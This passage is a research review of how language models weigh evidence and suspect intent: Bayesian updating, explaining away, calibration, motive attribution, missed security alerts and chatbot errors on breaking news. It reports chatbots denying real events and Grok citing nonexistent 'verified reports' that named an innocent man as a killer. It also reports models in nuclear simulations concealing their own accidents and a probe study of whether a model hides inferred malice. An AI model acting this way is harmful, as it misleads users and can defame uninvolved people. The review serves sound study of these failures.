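A bad posterior can come from a bad prior, a bad likelihood ratio or a failure to combine the two. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* attributes most errors to bad priors and finds the updating broadly correct. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways models can take in evidence and measured how far each departed from Bayes' rule. Some were nearly Bayesian, but others, which looked like learned rules of thumb, often did better on the task.

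Chen and colleagues conclude that the probabilities the models supplied were wrong. If so, applying Bayes' rule exactly carries the error into the result. Suppose a model treats the van report as 50 times as likely after sabotage as otherwise, when the right figure is five. Bayes' rule would raise the probability of sabotage from 1 percent to 34 percent. A cruder method that moved the estimate less could easily be closer to the correct 4.8 percent.

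Models can also get the arithmetic wrong. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes tests in two settings, 20Q and ProteinWorld, in which models gather evidence over several steps. Models that answered without reasoning first could not reliably compute even simple posteriors, and this held for old and new models from several families. The probability they gave to the correct hypothesis eventually fell more than 30 percentage points short of an ideal reasoner's.

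*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger models' updates follow Bayes' rule more consistently, with a correlation of .906 between consistency and the logarithm of model size. This is compatible with Samanta and colleagues' finding that larger models overshot, because a model whose likelihood ratios are all too large will overshoot consistently. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that reasoning before answering moves models towards the strategies humans use to draw inferences, which is an improvement only where people reason well. Developers can also train models directly on probabilistic updates, as Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes.

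The worst input is a likelihood of exactly 0, because it reduces a cause's probability to 0 whatever its prior. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave many such likelihoods. They told the models that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and asked how likely it was that the man was the doctor. They then said that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and asked again. They also asked what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, to calculate what the second answer should have been.

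Both models came close to the Bayesian answer. But in at least 99 percent of trials they estimated that exactly 0 percent of nurses perform surgery, whereas human participants tended to allow for a few. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so whoever performed surgery must be the doctor. Claude's final answer was 100 percent in all 210 trials when it estimated the percentages first, but the median was 95 percent when the order was reversed. Similarly, a chatbot that assumed failing transformers never flash blue-white would go from a 1 percent chance of sabotage to certainty after one video of such a flash.

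The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to a separate finding. Vitali and Banaji had the models estimate whether a man or a woman was a pilot, and then rate a person who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. On 7-point scales for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, GPT-4o gave median ratings of 2 and Claude of 1, while people gave 3 to 4. They argue that the models condemned the kind of reasoning they had just used.

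This seems too harsh, at least on accuracy. If nurses never perform surgery, as the models had estimated in the hospital experiment, then the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and the person is wrong to rank them. The low fairness ratings could still matter for incidents, because some relevant base rates concern nationalities or political movements, and a model that treats such a rate as offensive may leave it out of its answer.

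### Explaining away

Confirming one cause can also make another less likely. Suppose a storm strong enough to bring down a power line occurs on 10 percent of nights and sabotage on 1 percent. Assume the two are independent, either one always causes an outage, and nothing else does. An outage then occurs on 10.9 percent of nights. Given an outage, the probability of sabotage is 1/10.9, or about 9 percent. If the user then mentions such a storm that night, the probability falls back to 1 percent, because the storm would have caused the outage with or without sabotage.

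This is an example of explaining away, in which learning that one sufficient cause was present lowers the probability of another. Here, learning about the storm lowers the probability of sabotage back to its base rate. The probability would fall less if saboteurs preferred stormy nights.

Learning that there was no storm has the opposite effect, and the size of that effect depends heavily on the list of causes. If storms and sabotage are the only possible causes, an outage on a calm night must be sabotage. If equipment faults also independently cause an outage on 5 percent of nights, the probability of sabotage is 0.01/0.0595, or about 17 percent.

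Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and several versions of Gemini 2.5, with 48 students on problems of this form. The problems described two causes of one effect, in stories about the economy, the weather or society, and gave no probabilities. They measured explaining away as how much the probability of one cause fell when the other was present rather than absent, given that the effect occurred. The students scored about 0.1. Most models scored well above that, and asking them to reason step by step raised many of the scores further.

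The outage example suggests that weak explaining away, which psychologists usually treat as a human bias, may instead come from allowing for unlisted causes. The correct score is 0.99 if storms and sabotage are the only possible causes, but adding equipment faults lowers it to 0.16, not far from the students' figure. Dettki and colleagues also found that people allowed more for causes the problem hadn't mentioned, while most models treated the listed causes as nearly the only ones. Neither approach was wrong, since the problems left open whether other causes were possible.

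The models' approach is riskier for real incidents. A user who asks "was it the storm or sabotage?" has named only two of dozens of possible causes. If the weather turns out to have been calm, a model that considers only those two will put far too much probability on sabotage. Adding "some other cause" as an option with a realistic prior would reduce the problem. The test used no malicious causes, so it gives no evidence on whether models favour intent over accident.

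A model can also infer a cause where there is none. Suppose a district has outages on 40 of the 100 nights when residents report drones and on 40 of the 100 nights when they don't. An outage is equally likely with or without drones, even though the two occurred together 40 times. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 sets of patient records with this pattern. Each set listed 20 to 100 patients, who had recovered equally often with and without a treatment. The models rated the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

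The median rating was 75.7 for GPT-4o-Mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-Mini never gave the correct answer of 0, Claude gave it in 4.6 percent of cases and Gemini in 20.5 percent. Ratings were no lower for invented medicines and diseases than for real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, which a model could reasonably rate above 0 based on prior knowledge.

The test probably exaggerates the error somewhat. Models may avoid the ends of a scale, and a few dozen patients are too few to rule out a small effect. These were also older models, and Carro and colleagues did not ask them to reason step by step. Even so, 75.7 is a very high rating for a treatment that made no difference. A list of nights when drones and outages coincided could easily mislead a model that makes this error, especially if the list left out the nights when they didn't.

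### Calibration in general

Models are also overconfident on ordinary questions. Michael and colleagues, who preregistered their analysis plan, tested their 11 models on science, logic, reading and general knowledge as well as the life-table questions. Average confidence was 88 percent and average accuracy was 79 percent. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When guessing age at death, they put the chance of being within one year at 34.2 percent, when it was actually 9.6 percent, and the chance of being within 20 years at 80.5 percent, when it was actually 92 percent.

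If the same pattern holds for incidents, a chatbot will be most overconfident when it names a very specific cause. "A technician misconfigured a router" is like a guess to within a year, while "some kind of technical fault" is like a guess to within 20 years. The reasoning models again did better on the life-table questions. Their stated confidence correlated with their true chance of being right at .94 on average, compared with .48 for the chat models.

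*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open models were up to 26 percent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. A chatbot that has told someone an outage was probably sabotage may therefore be overconfident in that theory when asked how sure it is. In the experiments, presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced overconfidence. The paper also found that post-training harms calibration.

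AI looks much more capable in forecasting contests. In the summer of 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports a similar result for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records.

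Forecasting well requires finding a sensible base rate and adjusting it, so these results suggest that AI systems can do both. But the Metaculus figure is for a team of the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Combining forecasts can cancel some of the random errors in a single reply. Someone who asks a chatbot about a blackout gets only one reply, from a system that nobody has selected for its forecasting record.

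Forecasting questions also have definite answers by a known date, while the cause of an incident may stay in dispute for years. A contest could come close to asking for the cause by asking whether investigators will have blamed sabotage by the end of March, but it would reward predicting the investigators' conclusion even if that conclusion was wrong.

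## Do models suspect intent too often or too rarely?

Blaming a downed power line on sabotage rather than a storm means attributing a bad motive to someone. A model's estimate of how likely sabotage is may therefore depend on how readily it attributes bad motives to people. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), which compared the motives that models and people attribute to a whistleblower in a story about medical fraud.

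In the story, a doctor called Schmitt bills a health insurer for services that nobody provided. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells nobody or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Respondents rate twelve statements about what Bauer wanted, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements cover each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm. One of the statements about a wish to harm is "Dr Bauer wanted to humiliate others".

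The human ratings came from two samples, of 125 and 742 people, that Brotzeller and colleagues had collected earlier. Wu and Shi gave the same statements to the open model Gemma 4 12B and to four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. For each version of the story, each model answered as 200 invented members of the German public. Wu and Shi also reused ratings by five other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026).

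When Bauer reported the fraud, all ten models rated the wish to harm lower than people did, by 0.08 to 2.35 points. They also rated self-interest lower and concern for others higher. But when Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated all four motives lower than people did, including the two good ones, so its ratings were not consistently more favorable than people's.

People and models also inferred different motives from the act of reporting. Wu and Dreher found that people's ratings of the wish to harm were 0.66 points higher when Bauer reported the fraud than when he stayed silent, while the five models' ratings changed by between −0.38 and +0.49 points. Reporting hardly changed people's ratings of concern for others, but it raised the models' ratings by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

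### What a grudge does to the answer

Asking someone to rate a wish to harm suggests the idea to them, so Wu and Shi also looked at open-ended answers from people and Gemma. In a similar story, an insurance employee called Stephan learns that colleagues have misled customers. For an earlier study, 201 people had each read one of four versions and explained why Stephan acted as he did. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then sorted all the answers by motive without being told whether a person or Gemma had written them.

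Wu and Shi repeated the test with one added sentence, which gave Stephan a grudge against the colleagues. As a control, they used a sentence of about the same length saying that he had moved an armchair in his apartment. These are the percentages of answers that mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues:

| | Told nobody | Told the company | Told the regulator | Told a newspaper |
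|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.5 | 11.8 | 9.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma, with the armchair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Gemma, with the grudge | 69 | 61 | 55 | 93 |

For incidents, this suggests a model that gives intent a very low probability by default but raises it sharply once it has a reason to. Suppose it starts with a 0.2 percent chance of sabotage when the right figure is 1 percent, and treats a report of a van by the substation as 100 times as likely if there was sabotage as if there wasn't, when the right ratio is five. Before the report, its estimate is five times too low. Afterwards, its odds are 100 to 499, a probability of about 17 percent, when the answer should be 4.8 percent. Such a model could underestimate sabotage in a test without clues and overestimate it in a test with one.

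The table exaggerates how much Gemma's view changed, however. A one-sentence explanation usually includes only the top one or two motives. If adding the grudge moved the wish to harm from third place to first, the share of explanations that mention it could rise from almost none to a large majority after only a modest change in probability. In the hospital story, where Gemma gave ratings, adding a sentence about resentment had a much smaller effect, raising the rating of the wish to harm by a fifth of the distance between texts about someone acting to help and texts about someone acting to harm.

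A chatbot that names only the most likely cause of an outage would produce the same kind of jump. With the three independent clues in the earlier example, the probability of sabotage rises from 1 percent to 5, 20 and then 56 percent. The chatbot would not mention sabotage until the third clue, and would then give it as the only explanation, even if its probabilities were correct at every step.

The table doesn't show directly that the grudge affected Gemma too much either, since no people read the version with the grudge. They might have reacted just as strongly. The best sign of an overreaction is the version in which Stephan tells nobody. Silence protects the colleagues, but 69 percent of Gemma's completions still gave a wish to harm as a reason. Revenge shouldn't be the usual explanation for silence, though it is possible if, for example, he wants them to get into deeper trouble. A chatbot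 with this habit might blame an outage on a hostile group that had threatened the grid, even if the group had no way of causing it.

Adding the irrelevant sentence about the armchair hardly affected how often Gemma's completions mentioned a wish to harm, but it changed how often they mentioned duty. The share mentioning duty rose from 35 to 72 percent when Stephan told the company and fell from 25 to 2 percent when he went to a newspaper. Such large changes from an irrelevant sentence are a reason not to read too much into any single percentage.

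### Was the malice hidden or missing?

Models might rate malice low because they don't infer it, or they might infer it and still give it a low rating, perhaps because post-training has penalised accusations. Wu and Shi tried to distinguish these explanations by comparing Gemma's ratings with its internal state.

The test items were built from 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that are identical except for the sentence giving the motive. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog. Depending on the version, he does so because the lease forbids pets, because the dog is alone all day, because he wants the tenant's larger flat, or because he wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument about noise.

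Wu and Shi had Gemma read these texts and recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For each motive, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to estimate whether that motive is present. They then gave Gemma the whistleblower story and stopped just before it answered with a digit from 1 to 6. At that point, they used the probe to estimate the motive from Gemma's activations and calculated an average rating from the probabilities of the six digits.

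To compare the two, they put both on a common scale:

index = (x − x₀) / (x₁ − x₀)

Here x is the probe's output or the rating for the whistleblower, x₁ is its average for texts that state the motive, and x₀ is its average for texts that state the opposite motive. They treated duty and the wish to harm as opposites, and likewise concern for others and self-interest. If Gemma were hiding a motive, the rating would be lower than the internal reading. These are the results when Bauer told the authorities:

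| Motive | Internal reading | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma's answers did not conceal an internal reading of malice. For the two bad motives, its ratings and internal readings were both low and did not differ by a statistically significant amount. For the two good motives, its ratings were well above the internal readings. Gemma even rated Bauer's sense of duty higher than that of people in texts that explicitly said they had acted from duty.

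The probe detected malice when the story said that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt, with its reading rising to between 0.90 and 1.01. Wu and Shi also changed Gemma's activations directly, by adding most of the average difference between its activations for texts about harm and for texts about duty. This raised Gemma's average rating of the wish to harm to the human level, which suggests that the ratings depend on what the probe was trained to detect.

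The evidence against hiding is weaker than the evidence for added virtue. For the wish to harm, the rating was 0.12 below the internal reading when Bauer told the hospital and 0.15 below it when he told the authorities. Hiding would produce gaps in this direction, and these correspond to roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on the six-point scale. Gemma's ratings were 0.47 to 0.97 points below people's, so hiding could explain part of that difference. A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated way. Wu and Shi could examine only Gemma's activations, so the Claude models may give similar ratings for different reasons.

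This distinction affects whether recalibrating a model's answers can correct the bias. Recalibration could reduce overstated virtue, but it cannot uncover an inference of malice that the model never made.

### Motives are not causes

"Too low" in these studies means lower than people's ratings, but nobody knows how many whistleblowers act out of spite. Rosset's work on ambiguous sentences suggests that people may be too suspicious, in which case the models could be closer to the truth.

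The whistleblower studies also leave out the main uncertainty about an incident, which is whether anyone acted at all. That may be unclear after a blackout, but Bauer certainly acted on purpose, and only the motive is in doubt.

Models can attribute more intent than people do when someone knowingly causes harm. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect more intentional when it is bad than when it is good. In one of the paper's 80 scenarios, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. After post-training, three small models gave such harms intentionality ratings of 8.1 to 9.9 out of 10, compared with 7.6 from people. The models rated bad side effects 1.6 to 3.8 points higher than good ones, and people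 rated them 3.15 points higher.

Before post-training, the difference was at most about half a point. Raimondi and colleagues also nearly eliminated it by replacing one layer's activations with those from before post-training. A model with this bias might call a blackout deliberate because a company had skipped maintenance to save money and knew the risk. Under the definition used here, that cause is mundane, since the company didn't mean to cause the blackout.

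*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) includes the test closest to a real incident, in which five simulated advisers discussed the sinking of a ship with the loss of everyone aboard. All five immediately raised mechanical failure or an accident as possible causes, and most eventually called hostile intent "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The deaths had little effect on their judgement, whereas people in Leman and Cinnirella's study were more inclined to believe in a conspiracy when the president died. The advisers' caution is consistent with the low default suspicion in the whistleblower studies, but the scenario has no correct answer, so it can't show whether they suspected intent too rarely.

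Nuclear crisis simulations produced the opposite result. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes 21 games between models, 18 of which had at least one accidental escalation. Models interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. GPT-5.2, for example, attributed one to an opponent's "consistent escalation bias". However, the models never told each other about their own accidents, and most escalations in a game like this may well be deliberate. If so, suspicion could be reasonable, and the mistake would be ignoring the possibility of an accident.

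How suspicious a model seems also depends on the prompt. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that models given a simple prompt were biased towards judging texts truthful. When asked to reason step by step, smaller models, especially Mistral-7B, shifted towards judging texts deceptive. Larger models leaned towards "truthful" with every prompt, but were not much more accurate.

### Missing real attacks

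Computer security offers a better test because researchers can know which events were attacks. Security software produces alerts, most of them false alarms, and somebody has to decide which to investigate further. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 this job for 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from a staged attack. The model could search the surrounding records before closing an alert or passing it to a human analyst. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the work, and even the best missed 40.4 percent of the attack alerts.

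The model was especially likely to dismiss an attack when its searches found nothing. In one set-up, it dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts after finding no records and 30.3 percent after finding some. But in Tsegai and colleagues' figures, empty searches were about as common for harmless alerts as for attack alerts. Across the five set-ups, at least 211 of 1,125 investigations of attack alerts (about 19 percent) found no records, as did at least 937 of 5,110 investigations of harmless ones (about 18 percent). The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so finding nothing should hardly have changed the model's estimate of how likely an attack was.

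Almost all of these alerts came from an attacker scanning a website for weak points, which leaves less obvious traces than a break-in. But *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found a similar problem in a test where 65 of 114 alerts were real. A model dismissed about 90 percent of the false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts where signs of an attack were visible to it. A low base rate can't justify those dismissals, since most of the alerts were real.

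GPT-4.1 missed far fewer attack alerts when Tsegai and colleagues had one copy of the model propose a decision, another challenge it and a third decide, and required stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. With these changes, it missed only 3.1 percent of the attack alerts, but the share of all alerts sent to analysts rose to 18.4 percent, from between 8.5 and 14.0 percent.

These results suggest that models don't respond strongly to every cue. Gemma responded strongly to a grudge, which explains why someone would do harm, while GPT-4.1 often dismissed technical traces of a real attack. Perhaps models react more to motive than to physical or technical evidence, though this is a guess because the tests used different models and tasks. If it's right, a chatbot explaining an incident would suspect a known enemy too readily and give too little weight to evidence such as a cut cable.

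### Agreeing that nothing is a coincidence

*Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that models are charitable. In the study, four open models rated their agreement with 126 statements from questionnaires about conspiracy beliefs, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The models were Gemma 3 27B, a version of it without safeguards, Qwen3 32B and Mistral-Small 24B.

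On average, the models agreed moderately that the truth is hidden from the public (3.8) and that there are no coincidences (3.4). They rejected claims about UFOs (2.2). The statement closest to the November outages was that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities. The models averaged 3.8 on it, while people in an earlier survey averaged 2.88. The models were more sceptical than people about whether secret organisations greatly influence politics (3.0 against 3.62).

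The scores are hard to interpret. Some of the statements are reasonable, such as that politicians usually don't reveal their true motives, so agreeing with them is not a sign of paranoia. The no-coincidence score is based on only eight statements, and the average includes the model without safeguards. The models also agreed moderately with statements in favour of open-minded thinking, so the scores may partly reflect a tendency to agree with whatever sounds plausible.

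The models were asked to "predict" an answer to each survey item but weren't told whose, so a model could predict that people would agree with a statement without endorsing it. The whistleblower ratings have a similar weakness, because those models answered as fictional Germans. Neither result directly shows what a chatbot would tell a user about a blackout.

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Rating Bauer's wish to harm means accusing a particular person, which agreeing with the statement about secret activities does not. A model could accept that secret plots are common and still be reluctant to blame anyone for a given event. The two studies also tested different models, which could explain the difference in results.

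Corso and colleagues suggest that training may address specific, explicit beliefs, such as those about UFOs, more thoroughly than a general conspiratorial outlook. If so, models are more likely to go wrong on new incidents. Plenty of text debunks the well-known theories, but none yet debunks theories about a blackout that began an hour ago, so the model has to rely on its general outlook.

Corso and colleagues also listed some conspiratorial statements in the prompt as a person's beliefs, and average agreement with conspiratorial statements rose above 4.5. The models were mostly following instructions, since the list specified whose views to predict. Gemma's reaction to the grudge was different because the grudge was evidence about Stephan.

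A more practical risk is that a model repeats a user's insinuations while helping with another task. In *CONSPIRED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) asked six models to make passages from conspiracy articles sound journalistic. The models often reproduced the conspiratorial framing, and did so more readily than they reproduced false claims from a fact-checking collection. GPT-4o was more likely to push back when a passage alleged evil intentions. A model might therefore push back more on a passage that says "Foreign agents blacked out the city" than on one that remarks how strange it is that three systems failed in one week.

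## How do chatbots handle events that are still unfolding?

Chatbots have denied events that really happened and have repeated false claims about who was responsible. The two best-documented cases are the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Chatbots made both errors about Kirk's killing. Both acts were plainly deliberate, so neither case shows how chatbots choose between a fault and sabotage. But a chatbot asked about a blackout in the first hour faces the same difficulty, because its training ended months earlier and the web is full of early reports and guesses.

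### Denying a real event

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, *Wired* asked Perplexity and the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. According to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the user's confusion on sensational headlines and social media. Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers, said that credible reporting did not support the question's premise. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

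CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) argues that the training cut-off, the date after which a model has no training data, can't be the real reason for ChatGPT's error. This version's cut-off was September 2024, but when CJR's researchers asked it the same question again on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The chatbots that got it right also had old training data. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, list cut-offs of January 2025 for the Claude and Gemini models they tested a month later.

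CJR attributes these failures to the decision whether to search. Searching costs money and slows the answer down, so companies use automated systems to guess which questions need it. Perplexity's spokesperson said its system had flagged *Wired*'s question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it. If the claim's strangeness triggered the flag, a low prior made the chatbot less likely to look for evidence before it had seen any.

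A low prior for the raid was reasonable, since the United States rarely captures foreign presidents. But without a search, ChatGPT had no further evidence against the raid. Training data that end in September 2024 contain no reports of a January 2026 raid whether or not it happened, so the absence of reports has a likelihood ratio of 1. "I can't tell without searching" would have been a much better answer than a flat denial.

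Finding no reports of an event is stronger evidence against it when a search would have found some if the event were real. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that correctly rejected a video of an asteroid hitting the moon. Such a collision would make news worldwide, so the lack of reports was strong evidence that the video was fake.

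A chatbot can also find good reports through search and still discount them. Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. ChatGPT drew on news articles about the capture but treated them as speculative and rejected the premise, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture.

Suppose the prior probability of such a capture is 1 in 10,000, and several newsrooms with their own reporters are a million times as likely to announce it if it happened as if it didn't, since they would very rarely all invent the same invasion. Their reports raise the odds from 1:9,999 to 1,000,000:9,999, a probability of about 99 percent. For a chatbot to still rate the capture as doubtful after reading those reports, it would need a far lower prior or a very low estimate of the newsrooms' reliability.

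It is also easy to pick the wrong base rate for a surprising report. In the study of short videos, a model decided that a genuine video of a steel bar impaling someone at a building site was fake because it considered the accident "highly improbable". The relevant base rate was the share of such videos that are genuine, not the chance of such an accident on a given day at a given site. People film and share accidents because they are unusual, so the accident's rarity is weak evidence that the video is fake.

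### Naming the wrong man

A gunman killed Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. The next day, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, wrote in at least a dozen posts that he was alive, according to CBS News. It also called the FBI's reward offer a hoax. Perplexity's account on X described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement about the death was a fabrication. Grok eventually described Kirk as dead, but Futurism found that it later changed its answer back and called the reports satirical.

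Grok too readily confirmed a false rumour about who killed Charlie Kirk. The rumour, which spread on X, was that police had identified the gunman as a Democrat from Utah. When users asked whether this was true, Grok said yes and cited "verified reports" from CNN, the *New York Times* and Fox News. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025) points out that none of them had reported this. Grok had made one rumour look like three independent reports. The accused man was a 77-year-old retired banker who said he had been in Toronto at the time. CBS News counted 10 posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before officials named one. Grok later wrote that the man had been "falsely accused", but by then his name and face had spread widely on X.

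A rough base rate alone would have justified caution. Reuters' *Rumors, misinformation about Charlie Kirk killing rampant on social media* (2025) describes posts that blamed five different people, including the banker, a man in a video of an arrest in California and a woman who had been in Seattle. If there was one gunman, at most one of the five could be guilty. The average probability of guilt was therefore at most 20 percent before anyone looked at the details, and lower if the gunman might be somebody else. All five identifications were wrong.

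More scepticism would have helped Grok assess the claim that the banker was the suspect, but not the reports of the death. The evidence for the death (official statements, authentic video and reporting from the scene) was much stronger than the evidence against the banker.

Searching the web lets a chatbot find information newer than its training data, but it also exposes the chatbot to rumours. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* cites an audit in which NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news nearly twice as often as a year earlier. NewsGuard attributed the increase to chatbots refusing fewer questions and now drawing on live search results, which propagandists had sometimes seeded with false stories.

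### Does more news improve a model's judgement?

More news doesn't always help models forecast events. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 prediction-market questions about events in the first half of 2025, after the models' training cut-offs. Each model answered every question once without news and once with up to ten news excerpts published before the question was created.

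One question was whether American tariffs on China would be above 150 percent by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly answered no with 85 percent confidence. After reading headlines from April and May suggesting that tariffs were likely to rise to that level, it answered yes with 65 percent confidence. Its odds for "yes" had gone from 15:85 to 65:35, so it had treated the headlines as about ten times as likely to appear if the increase was coming than if it wasn't. But newspapers print speculation about tariffs in both cases, so a sensible likelihood ratio would have been much closer to 1. Karkar and Chopra call this mistake rumour overweighting. A model could easily make the same mistake after a blackout, when "officials fear sabotage" is a likely headline whatever the cause.

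They also found that models gave too much weight to the latest news and sometimes misinterpreted the question after reading it. Without news, one model correctly predicted that applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. When given news excerpts, it interpreted MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered no.

Averaged over the 25 questions in each category, the accuracy of the four models changed as follows:

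| Category | Without news (%) | With news (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |

With so few questions per category, some of these differences may be due to chance. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 64 to 62 percent. The newest model, GPT-5, did at least as well with news as without it in every category, and its overall accuracy rose from 63 to 66 percent. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each lost between 2 and 4 points. Better models may therefore be less easily misled by rumours, though GPT-5's gain was only five questions.

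The effect of the news on calibration is harder to judge because there seems to be a problem with the confidence scores. Karkar and Chopra use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88 percent of the geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If a model gives its chosen answer at least a 50 percent chance, the squared difference is at most 0.25 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so GPT-4.1's score should be no higher than 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. One explanation is that the scoring treated some confident "no" answers as confident "yes" answers.

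### Finding facts and noticing false ones

Web search is much more useful when the answer has already been published. Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC News reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right, Grok 4 95.0 percent, and GPT-5 85.0 percent. On the American and Canadian questions, turning off web search lowered the chatbots' accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points.

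These figures somewhat overstate the chatbots' accuracy. Accuracy was about 16 points lower without multiple-choice options on a day when the researchers tried both formats. Suzgun and colleagues also note that BBC stories are unusually easy to find online.

Failing to find the right source is a more common problem than overriding it, though both appear in the Maduro case. Of 1,497 wrong answers, 71.5 percent came from failing to find relevant material or from finding a different source with different details. In another 8.2 percent, or roughly 1 percent of all answers, the chatbot overrode what it had found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. For Gemini 3 Pro, that share was 21.2 percent of errors. Chatbots that find a good report usually follow it, at least when the news is no more surprising than a typical BBC story.

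They did much worse when the question itself contained a mistake. For four days, Suzgun and colleagues also changed a detail in each American and Canadian question. One question asked what share of a conservative policy plan the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", when the figure in the article came from a different organisation. The chatbots could now also answer that there was insufficient information. This table compares their accuracy on ordinary questions from the same region, over the full two weeks, with the results on 100 altered questions:

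| Chatbot | Ordinary questions right (%) | False premise noticed (%) | Altered questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 97 | 59 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 80 | 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96 | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | 36 | 19 |

Claude pointed out the false premise in 78 percent of cases but chose the right answer in only 46 percent, so it sometimes identified the problem and still picked a wrong option. That is still better than accepting the premise without warning the user, as GPT-5 did in most cases.

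The altered details were subtle, and many people would miss them too. A user who asks "Which group sabotaged the grid?" before anyone has established sabotage makes a more obvious assumption, which a chatbot might be more likely to challenge. But the test suggests that chatbots tend to look for an answer that fits the question. After a blackout, a chatbot that did this would find groups that might have sabotaged the grid without checking whether anyone had.

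ChatGPT made the opposite mistake when it rejected a true premise about Maduro. A chatbot that learned to distrust every surprising question would do better on the altered questions but worse on questions about surprising events that really happened.

### Old and new conspiracy theories

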